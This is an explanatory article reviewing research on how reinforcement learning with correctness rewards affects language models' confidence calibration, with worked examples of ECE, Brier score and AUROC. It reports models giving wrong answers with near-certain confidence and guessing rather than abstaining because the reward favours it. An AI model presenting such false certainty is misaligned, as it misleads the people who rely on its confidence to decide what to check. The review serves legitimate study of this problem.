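# Training language models to give calibrated confidence during reinforcement learning

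## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be calibrated?

A language model can give, with each answer, an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. This estimate is called its confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A model is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if its confidence is lower.

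People need confidence estimates to decide when to trust a machine's output and when to check it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a car that should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector is unsure, and a diagnostic system that should pass doubtful cases to a doctor. People need these estimates from language models too, but a common way of training the models does little to provide them. Much of the models' recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and an algorithm reinforces the ones that earn a reward. The reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is right, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. Several research groups have therefore tried to train confidence and answers in the same run. Whether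 they have succeeded depends partly on what counts as good confidence, and the usual measures can give conflicting results.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as a condition on every confidence level p between 0 and 1:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

If a model is calibrated, eighty of every hundred predictions it makes at 0.8 confidence should be correct. This condition applies only to groups of answers, because each individual answer is either right or wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that the probability describes what a predictor with limited information and computing time could expect.

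Calibration also doesn't measure accuracy, the share of answers that are right. A model that gets 30% of its answers right and assigns 30% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated but not very useful. Calibration also doesn't guarantee discrimination, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Someone with time to check only a tenth of a model's answers needs discrimination to choose which ones to check, while judging whether a 5% risk of error is tolerable requires the confidence number itself to be correct.

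Nearly all the experiments use the same three measures. In the formulas, N is the number of answers, qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and cᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** starts by sorting the answers into M bins by confidence, for example 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. Within each bin one takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, then averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers nₘ that it holds:

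ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

A lower calibration error is better. Bins are needed because, in a finite dataset, few answers share exactly the same confidence. Damani and colleagues use ten bins. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence, and a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal.

**The Brier score** needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and here too lower is better:

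Brier = (1 / N) · Σᵢ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one, which makes it a candidate for a training reward.

**AUROC** is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, one moves a threshold through all confidence levels and plots the share of right answers above the threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. The area has a simpler reading. Pair every right answer with every wrong one, and count 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise:

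AUROC = (sum of the counts) / (number of right answers × number of wrong answers)

A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one. At 0.5, confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

### Ten questions with six right answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Its accuracy is 60% whatever confidence it states, but the other measures depend heavily on that confidence.

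| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on every answer | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 99% on the six right answers, 98% on the four wrong ones | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

If the model gives 90% confidence on every answer, all ten answers fall into one bin, and the gap is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33. Replacing 90% with 60% reduces the gap to zero and the Brier score to (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. The AUROC is 0.5 in both cases because every correct answer has the same confidence as every incorrect one.

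When the model gives some answers 80% confidence and the rest 40%, each group's accuracy matches its confidence, so ECE is again zero. Of the 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in 12, the two are tied in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. The Brier score falls to 0.20.

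ECE is therefore the same for a model that always gives 60% confidence and one that gives its better answers higher confidence than its worse ones. Only the second model's confidence helps in deciding which answers to check. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) write that ECE "completely fails to capture the confidences' discriminative power". Their extreme case is a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and gives each guess 50% confidence, which earns it a perfect ECE. The bottom row of the table shows the opposite failure, where the ranking is perfect but every answer given 98% confidence is wrong.

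The Brier score, where lower is better, responds to both properties, which makes it useful but harder to interpret. On these questions, a constant confidence equal to the 60% accuracy scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Giving 90% throughout adds the square of the calibration gap, 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.33. Splitting the answers into groups with 80% and 40% accuracy, and giving each group a confidence equal to its accuracy, lowers the original 0.24 by 0.2² = 0.04, the variance of the group accuracies around the overall 60%. The 0.24 baseline depends on how hard the questions are. At 90% accuracy it would be only 0.09, so Brier scores tend to look better on easy tests.

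An easy test can also lower ECE. A model that always gives 90% confidence cuts its ECE from 0.30 to 0.10 when its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, raise this problem for reinforcement learning, where accuracy normally rises during the run. They add a measure called positive calibration error, which uses the ECE formula but counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It isolates overconfidence, although rising accuracy can still lower it.

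In an appendix, Damani and colleagues compare two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. One copy was rewarded only for correct answers. The other was also rewarded according to how well its stated confidence matched whether it was correct, a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Both copies then got about 91% right on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The copy rewarded only for correctness stated confidence between 85 and 100% on nearly every question and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09, while the RLCR copy had an ECE of 0.30.

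The correctness-only copy's confidence did not help identify which answers were wrong, even though its low ECE made it look much better calibrated than the RLCR copy. Its AUROC was 0.50, against 0.73 for the RLCR copy. Its ECE was low because it got most of that test's questions right. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, it got 12.4% right and had an ECE of 0.88. Across all seven test sets in the main comparison, its ECE equals one minus its accuracy, to within rounding, which is the score of a model that always states 100% confidence.

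Damani and colleagues call the good result on CommonsenseQA a spurious correlation, and this seems right. Still, the RLCR copy did not do well there. Its Brier score was also worse, at 0.17 against 0.09. Fewer than 9% of its answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of its ECE, and the rest must come from underconfidence. It ranked its answers tolerably well, but its stated confidence was far too low for an easy test.

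### Where confidence comes from

Researchers get a confidence estimate from a language model in four ways, and the choice of method affects both the quality of the estimate and how training can change it.

*Token probabilities.* A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Ma and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, while Damani and colleagues average them over the tokens of the final answer. This average can be overconfident when a model reasons in writing first, because the model has usually settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning and is nearly certain of each token when it writes the answer out. On HotpotQA, the average had the highest AUROC of any method Damani and colleagues compared, 0.72, but its ECE was 0.36. It ranked answers well but was badly overconfident,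 as in the table's bottom row, though less extremely.

*Verbalized confidence* is confidence that the model writes as text, usually as a number. Any reader can use it, even when the developer does not expose token probabilities. A model can produce it without special training, although the number may then be unreliable.

*Agreement between samples.* One asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and takes the share of responses that arrive at the same answer. Seven matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 70%. The method multiplies the computing cost, and it needs some way to decide when two differently worded answers are the same. Tian and colleagues used ten samples per question as their estimate of a model's own probabilities, and compared this with verbalized numbers. For OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, asking for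 a number lowered ECE from 0.140 to 0.068. The advantage was much less consistent for the open model Llama-2-70B-Chat. (The "AUC" in their results measures accuracy as one discards the least confident answers, and is not comparable with AUROC.)

A separate classifier or probe can estimate whether a model's answer is correct. Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier that reads the question and the first model's solution and outputs a probability that the solution is correct. They also tried a probe, a small linear model that takes the first model's internal representation of the question and solution as input. The classifier is much more expressive than the probe, but it requires training and running two large models.

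### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by repeating one cycle many times. The model receives a question and generates several responses, which differ because generation involves chance. A reward function gives each response a numerical score. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in high-reward responses more likely and those in low-reward responses less likely. The adjusted model generates the responses in the next cycle.

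In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the standard reward, which is 1 if the response is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues compare the model's answer with the reference character by character, and for mathematics they use a program that recognizes equivalent expressions. The reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so a correct answer earns 1 whether the model was 55% or 99% confident in it.

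Most of the experiments on confidence use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper alternative to proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of G responses to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each response i, with reward rᵢ, receives an advantage

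Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the response's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Take a group of ten responses of which six are correct. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each correct response has an advantage of about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. If all ten are correct, every reward equals the mean and the advantages are zero. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with its peers for the same prompt, which is why GRPO often runs with many samples per question.

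In this basic form of GRPO, every token in a response receives the same advantage, including any tokens that state a confidence. To restrain the update, GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the benefit from changing a token's probability too far in one step and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

The details vary between experiments. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and scored them with a learned reward model, whereas RLVR uses a checker. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 and left out the drift penalty. They also didn't divide by the standard deviation, and thought that omitting this step might help the model learn from cases where its confidence was extremely wrong.

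### Concurrent, staged and post-hoc calibration

A developer who wants calibrated confidence from such a model can work on it at different times.

Concurrent calibration trains confidence in the same reinforcement learning run as task performance. In RLCR, for example, the reward from the start of the run is the correctness reward minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. Concurrent methods can also use separate rewards for the two objectives. Ma and colleagues assign one reward to the reasoning tokens and another to the confidence tokens within a single run.

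Staged calibration trains a model's confidence in a second round, after task training has ended. Damani and colleagues tested a version of this as a comparison method. They continued reinforcement learning on their finished RLVR model with the Brier score as the only reward, applying the updates only to the part of the response where the model analyses its uncertainty and states a number. The same weights still produce the answers, so a second round can change the answers even if only the confidence is meant to change. Ma and colleagues call methods that put confidence into reinforcement learning "calibration-aware RL", a label that doesn't distinguish staged from concurrent training.

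Post-hoc calibration also comes after task training, but it leaves the answers unchanged. It includes the classifiers and probes of Damani and colleagues, however much compute they take to train, because the model that answers the questions does not change. It also includes the much simpler corrections that Guo and colleagues study, which pass a network's confidence through a function with one or a few adjustable parameters. The best known is temperature scaling, which uses a single parameter to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. Researchers fit this parameter on held-out questions and assume that later questions will come from the same distribution.

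A correction of this kind can repair calibration without improving discrimination. If a model gives 90% confidence on every answer and is right 60% of the time, the best correction replaces every 90% with 60%. ECE falls from 0.30 to zero, but AUROC stays at 0.5. A classifier can also improve discrimination, because it can use the question and the solution as well as the original confidence. Concurrent training can use the same information, but the model's accuracy changes during the run, so a confidence that was correct early on will be too low later if the answers improve.

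## Does reinforcement learning make language models overconfident?

The suspicion that reinforcement learning makes language models overconfident predates RLVR. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 plotted the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. For GPT-4, this stage included reinforcement learning from human ratings. The probabilities that the model assigned to its answers closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but the match was clearly worse afterwards. How much calibration worsens depends partly on whether confidence is measured from the numbers a model states or from the probabilities it assigns, as Tian and colleagues showed by comparing the two.

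Researchers often say that RLVR, which rewards verified answers instead of human approval, has the same effect. Damani and colleagues write in their abstract that "ordinary RL hurts calibration", but their figures support a narrower claim.

### The same model before and after training

The most direct test is to train a model with a reward for correct answers only and compare it with the model it started from. Damani and colleagues did this four times, training Qwen2.5-7B once on HotpotQA and once on mathematics problems, and two other open models, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on HotpotQA. They tested each model in-domain, on the kind of question used in training, and out-of-domain, on other kinds.

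| Model and training questions | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | six other sets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | five other sets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
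| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 16.4% → 61.7% | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.55 → 0.51 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, HotpotQA | six other sets | 47.8% → 50.8% | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.56 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 61.1% → 62.7% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.53 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | six other sets | 62.8% → 65.5% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.59 → 0.62 |

In-domain, calibration error fell sharply in three of the four cases, but not because the models became less confident. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's average confidence on HotpotQA was at most about 93%, because average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE (0.397 + 0.53). After training, it stated 100% nearly every time. Its confidence therefore rose by about 7 points or more while its accuracy rose by 23, and the gap between them narrowed.

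Out of domain, the same model's accuracy hardly changed, so its extra confidence increased the calibration error. The clearest example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy was 39.5% before and after training while ECE rose from 0.51 to 0.60. On the competition problems of MATH-500, ECE rose from 0.49 to 0.61, but the model also lost 8 points of accuracy, which accounts for most of the change. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy improved and ECE fell slightly.

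The starting model was not well calibrated either. On CommonsenseQA, it got 88.6% of questions right with an ECE of 0.00, which means its average confidence was about 89%. On SimpleQA, it got only 13.5% right, and its ECE of 0.81 implies an average confidence of roughly 94%. It was, if anything, slightly more confident on the dataset where it was usually wrong. Damani and colleagues print one SimpleQA question, about who won an oceanography prize in 2018. The base model gave a wrong name with 95% confidence, and the RLVR model gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence.

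In these experiments, "RL hurts calibration" can mean that RLVR took Qwen2.5-7B from stating very high confidence to stating complete certainty. The little variation in its confidence disappeared, and its overconfidence grew wherever accuracy did not rise enough to match. However, RLVR usually lowered calibration error on the task it trained, and the model's confidence was already a poor guide to which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. The model became certain even though Damani and colleagues had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer two thirds of the HotpotQA training questions. On held-out questions of this kind, the RLVR model got 46% right and had an ECE of 0.54, so it was still claiming certainty when much of the evidence was missing.

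Even the narrower claim rests mainly on one model. Qwen3-8B showed almost no change on any measure of calibration, and OLMo's calibration error outside HotpotQA stayed at 0.48. In the second Qwen2.5-7B run, which trained on mathematics, the model then answered 49.7% of HotpotQA questions correctly, with a reported ECE of 0.55 and an AUROC of 0.50. An AUROC of 0.50 means the model's confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, in which case its ECE could hardly exceed 0.50 at that accuracy. One of the figures is therefore probably wrong, and the run's out-of-domain rise from 0.45 to 0.49 deserves little weight.

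Another problem is that Damani and colleagues asked the two models for confidence in different ways. They prompted the base model to give a number along with its answer. The RLVR model had learned a format with no place for confidence, so they let it finish, appended a sentence saying that thinking time was over, and had the model complete it with a number from 0 to 100. In a separate test, they gave the RLVR model a longer prompt that told it to analyze in writing what might be wrong before giving the number. Its ECE on the six other datasets fell from 0.46 to 0.39, marginally below the base model's 0.40, but on HotpotQA it fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

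Changing the prompt therefore made as much difference out-of-domain as all of the training had. RLVR may still have hurt calibration, because the base model never received the longer prompt and might have improved with it too. But the 0.06 rise in ECE is weak evidence about the effect of the reward, since the two models had to give their confidence in different ways. The near-total collapse onto 100% confidence is better evidence, though it was also observed with only one prompt.

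### Confidence during a training run

Ma and colleagues tracked confidence throughout a training run. They trained Qwen3-8B, with its extended reasoning mode switched off, on mathematics problems using GRPO for roughly 120 steps. The model's average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The standard deviation of its confidence fell from about 8 percentage points to 3 (a variance of 0.006 to about 0.001), so by the end it gave nearly every answer a similar, very high confidence. Positive calibration error, their measure of overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

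That curve is the clearest picture so far of a model becoming more confident during RLVR. It is less clear whether the model's calibration got worse, because the answer depends on the measure and on the source of the confidence. Ma and colleagues describe the curve as a result on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, but its first and last values match their averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with confidence taken from token probabilities. They also asked the same models to state their confidence.

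| Average over five mathematics benchmarks | Confidence from token probabilities | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% → 60.4% | 46.4% → 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| Positive calibration error | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.426 → 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 → 0.749 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

ECE fell for both token probabilities and verbalized confidence, as it did in-domain for Damani and colleagues. Higher accuracy is presumably the reason here too, since accuracy rose by 11 points. Positive calibration error, which measures overconfidence, rose for token probabilities but fell somewhat for verbalized confidence, which had started out more overconfident. The much-cited increase in overconfidence during GRPO is therefore a finding about token probabilities.

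The increase is hard to interpret for another reason. Positive calibration error counts only ECE's overconfident bins, so it can't be larger than ECE. Yet Ma and colleagues report a positive calibration error of 0.362 for token probabilities after GRPO, and an ECE of 0.248. They may have averaged over only the answers in overconfident bins rather than all answers. The increase would then mean that the overconfident answers became more overconfident on average, but it wouldn't show whether there were more of them.

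The fall in AUROC is easier to interpret, and perhaps more worrying. On mathematics, both kinds of confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the AUROC of verbalized confidence ended at 0.532, close to chance, which is 0.5. On programming, however, GRPO raised AUROC. It rose from 0.634 to 0.693 and from 0.659 to 0.788 on two editions of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition-style programming problems, and slightly on a third, easier set of coding tasks. Positive calibration error also increased on all three, so a model can evidently become more overconfident and better at ranking its own answers in the same run.

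Ma and colleagues also plotted reliability diagrams for several model families on mathematics competition questions before doing any RLVR themselves. Every model had an ECE above 0.3, mostly because of overconfidence. Here too, their RLVR started with models that were already overconfident.

### Models that reason at length

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that reasoning models were better at stating confidence than ordinary instruction-tuned models. Because reasoning models owe much of their skill to RLVR, this is evidence against the idea that RLVR makes models overconfident in general. The study compared six open reasoning models with instruction-tuned models built on the same four underlying networks, all of about 32 billion parameters. Each model worked through a question, assessed its own answer, and chose one of ten confidence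 levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Across six sets of questions, the reasoning model did better on all three measures (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of 36 comparisons.

Higher accuracy can't fully explain the reasoning models' better calibration. Yoon and colleagues included two sets of factual questions because long reasoning does little to help a model recall a fact. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its reasoning counterpart R1-Distill-Qwen got 71.8% and 72.7% right, but the ECE was 0.129 for the ordinary model and 0.042 for the reasoning model. The ordinary model gave more than 80% of its answers a confidence of around 85% or 95%, while the reasoning model used a wider range. On the second factual set, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4 but still had lower calibration error and a higher AUROC.

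The count of 33 needs a small correction because the published scores for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, agree to the third decimal in every column of the main results, which looks like a copying error. Without the Qwen3 comparisons, the reasoning model still did better in 27 of 30. In the three exceptions, which all involve other models, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the question format: when an ordinary model's answer was missing from the options, it picked the nearest one and lowered its confidence from 95% to 85%, which was enough to rank its answers fairly well.

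They then looked for the cause in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They cut it off at successive points, from beginning to end, and asked the model for an answer and a confidence each time. Calibration generally improved as the reasoning went on for the reasoning models, but not for the ordinary models. They also edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and gave it back to the model. Removing the explicit assessment of confidence raised ECE on TriviaQA only from 0.042 to 0.063. Removing the detours, where the model tries an alternative or goes back on a step, raised it to 0.161, about as high as with no reasoning.

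Yoon and colleagues also improved the calibration of non-reasoning models by showing them three examples of such reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA dropped from 0.150 to 0.029 without further training. Forcing a reasoning model to continue after it had finished did not reliably help, so the benefit does not seem to come from length itself.

The comparison by Yoon and colleagues is mostly evidence about a way of reasoning, and only indirectly about the reward. The models they compared differ in many ways besides RLVR. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen to imitate the output of another reasoning model, without a reward of its own, and the ordinary models had also been trained further after the base model stage. By contrast, the RLVR model of Damani and colleagues used on average only 92 tokens for a HotpotQA question, which leaves little room to reconsider an answer. It is plausible that a correctness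 reward raises confidence, that the long, self-correcting reasoning some training produces brings it back towards accuracy, and that the net result depends on which effect is stronger. Nobody has yet separated the two effects in a single large model.

Even with this improvement, the reasoning models are still far from well calibrated. R1-Distill-Qwen rarely gave a confidence below 55%. On the harder factual set, the reasoning models got between 45% and 57% of answers right, and their ECE ranged from 0.195 to 0.288.

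### Commercial reasoning models

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025) tested four reasoning models: OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek R1. Across five question sets and four prompt styles, the models were generally overconfident, often giving more than 85% confidence to wrong answers. They looked well calibrated on older tests that they had nearly mastered, but badly calibrated on SimpleQA and GPQA.

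We would expect this pattern from overconfident models whose confidence hardly changes between datasets. If it didn't change at all, the correlation between accuracy and ECE across datasets would be −1, which is what Mei and colleagues measured for Gemini. The correlation was −0.69 for Claude, the best calibrated of the four models overall, so its confidence varied with difficulty at least somewhat.

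Mei and colleagues also varied how much o3-mini and Claude could reason before answering. They report in the abstract that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but averaged over all the questions, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, raising reasoning from the lowest to the highest setting increased accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. Calibration worsened where extra reasoning could not help much, as on SimpleQA, where accuracy rose a little and ECE rose considerably more.

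They isolated the effect by looking only at questions that a model got wrong at every setting. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the model's average confidence. It rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Reasoning for longer about a question it gets wrong anyway seems to make a model more confident in its wrong answer. This is compatible with what Yoon and colleagues found, because their gains come from averages that include many questions the models could answer.

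In a final experiment, a fresh copy of the same model read the reasoning behind an answer and gave a new confidence. When told to look for flaws in the reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 became better calibrated, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude became more overconfident. Mei and colleagues suggest that this may be because of how Anthropic built Claude, but the model is closed-source, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic trained it to state calibrated confidence.

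The four models date from December 2024 to February 2025, and their developers have replaced them several times since. The results show that models of that generation could reason well and still be poorly calibrated. These results can't be used to predict how the models on sale in late 2026 would score.

### Questions without an answer

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. If someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight, the model should ask for it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions of this sort from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, while others lack essential information or have no known answer. A second language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

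The test included two reasoning models built from ordinary assistants, DeepSeek's R1 Distill Llama 70B (from Llama 3.3) and s1 (from Qwen2.5-32B). Both abstained less often than the original assistants when they should have abstained, by 24% on average. The drop extended to mathematics and science, which reasoning training concentrates on. Letting these models reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally worsened their abstention further.

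This 24% is a result about fine-tuning for reasoning, although much of the commentary attributes it to reinforcement learning. The two models learned mainly by imitating worked solutions. The evidence on RLVR itself comes from a smaller comparison, in which Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1, after each stage of its post-training: imitation of good responses, training on human preferences, and finally RLVR. Post-training as a whole improved abstention on most kinds of question, though not on those that lacked essential context, but the RLVR stage alone reduced abstention.

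That result comes closer to isolating the effect of RLVR than any comparison of finished models, because only one stage of training separates the two versions. But it comes from a single model, and abstention is a cruder measure than calibration. A model that never abstains could still be perfectly calibrated if it gave low confidence, such as 10%, to the answers it was likely to get wrong.

Kirichenko and colleagues also noticed in *AbstentionBench* that reasoning models often filled in missing information and gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that large reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems to some extent, but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. For these models, at least part of the problem is that their final answers omit uncertainty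 that was present earlier.

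## Why does training for correct answers produce confident errors?

A model rewarded only for correct answers gains nothing by reporting the doubts it had while reasoning. This only partly explains how a model comes to give wrong answers with near-certainty, and researchers have proposed several mechanisms. More than one may operate in the same model, and they don't all concern the same kind of confidence.

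### The incentive to guess

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of getting a question right. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, answering earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing would still earn more on average if the chance were only 1%.

GRPO turns this difference into pressure on the model to guess. If two of ten responses to a question are right, seven are wrong and one is "I don't know", the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each right answer then has an advantage of +2, while the wrong answers and the "I don't know" each have −0.5, so the update discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. If none of the ten is right, every advantage is zero and the update doesn't discourage "I don't know", so the pressure comes from questions on which guessing sometimes works.

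Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer. This is because an abstention always scores 0, and at least one possible answer has some chance of scoring 1.

Kalai and colleagues mainly criticize the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. If two models differ only in that one answers "I don't know" when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser scores higher on any test that counts only correct answers. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that nine, including GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, give no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, the rubric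 may place "I don't know" at 3 or 4, below a fair reply with factual errors at 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam, another of the nine, reports calibration error separately, and it was above 70% for most models, but the headline score is accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.5 a mistake loses 1 point, so the 20% guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and abstaining is better. At t = 0.75 the penalty should be 3 points by this formula, though the paper gives 2.

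The guessing incentive explains why a model answers when it doesn't know, but not why it lacks the knowledge. Kalai and colleagues trace that lack to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen often enough. They show that, under certain assumptions, if a pretrained model's probabilities match its training text, its error rate on such facts must be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by abstaining, but later training with a correctness reward discourages this. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date each time.

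The incentive argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is hard to fault, but the paper contains no training experiment. The closest evidence comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that the RLVR stage of Tülu 3 reduced abstention. The incentive also explains only why models give wrong answers instead of abstaining, not why they state high confidence in those answers. A model could give its best guess, add that it is 20% sure, and lose no reward.

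### Concentrating probability on one response

Pretraining tends to correct miscalibrated probabilities. Its cross-entropy loss penalizes a model for giving low probability to the text that came next. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probability of every response whose probability is above a certain threshold by a common factor and rescaling the rest. The rate at which the loss changes with this factor equals the model's miscalibration at that threshold. If the model were miscalibrated, this simple rescaling would therefore reduce the loss, and training would tend to make that adjustment. This plausibly explains why GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy before post-training.

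A correctness reward contains no such check. Ma and colleagues analyze what it favours instead. For a fixed question x, the expected reward is the total probability that the model gives to correct responses:

J = Σ π(y | x), summed over all correct responses y

According to their Proposition 4.1, any solution that maximizes J without an entropy term (an extra reward for keeping the output varied) puts probability 1 on a single correct response. They call this mode collapse and conclude that overconfidence follows from the structure of RLVR.

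The proposition as worded is too strong. J is a plain sum, so it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever all the probability lies on correct responses, however the model divides it among them. If three responses are correct, giving each a third of the probability is as good as giving everything to one. Ma and colleagues prove in their appendix that any distribution confined to correct responses is optimal. They then consider the extreme points of the solution set, which each put all the probability on a single response, and their conclusion holds only for those. Collapse onto one correct response is therefore optimal, but other solutions are equally good unless only one response is correct. A problem rarely has only one correct response, because a response here means the whole text, including the reasoning, and there are usually many correct ways to write it.

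The way the model reaches the maximum provides a better argument for concentration. In a toy model with one adjustable score per response, a higher score means a higher probability, and following the gradient of J changes each score at the rate π(y) × (reward − J). If two correct responses have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and wrong ones share the other 0.4, then J = 0.6. The first correct response's score rises at a rate of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the second's at 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the gap between them grows even though both are equally right. The process stops once J reaches 1, so it narrows the distribution without necessarily reducing it to a single response. A real network shares its weights among all responses and may behave differently.

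Even a full collapse onto a correct response does no harm on the question that produced it, because the model is both certain and right. Ma and colleagues explain confident errors by arguing that a network's outputs change continuously with its input, so a model that is extremely certain on its training questions will also be extremely certain on sufficiently similar ones, where the same response may be wrong. This is reasonable, but they don't specify how similar the questions have to be, and they didn't test the argument separately. Their evidence is that average confidence rose during their GRPO run, which had no penalty for drifting away from the starting model. That rise is consistent with their argument, but also with other explanations.

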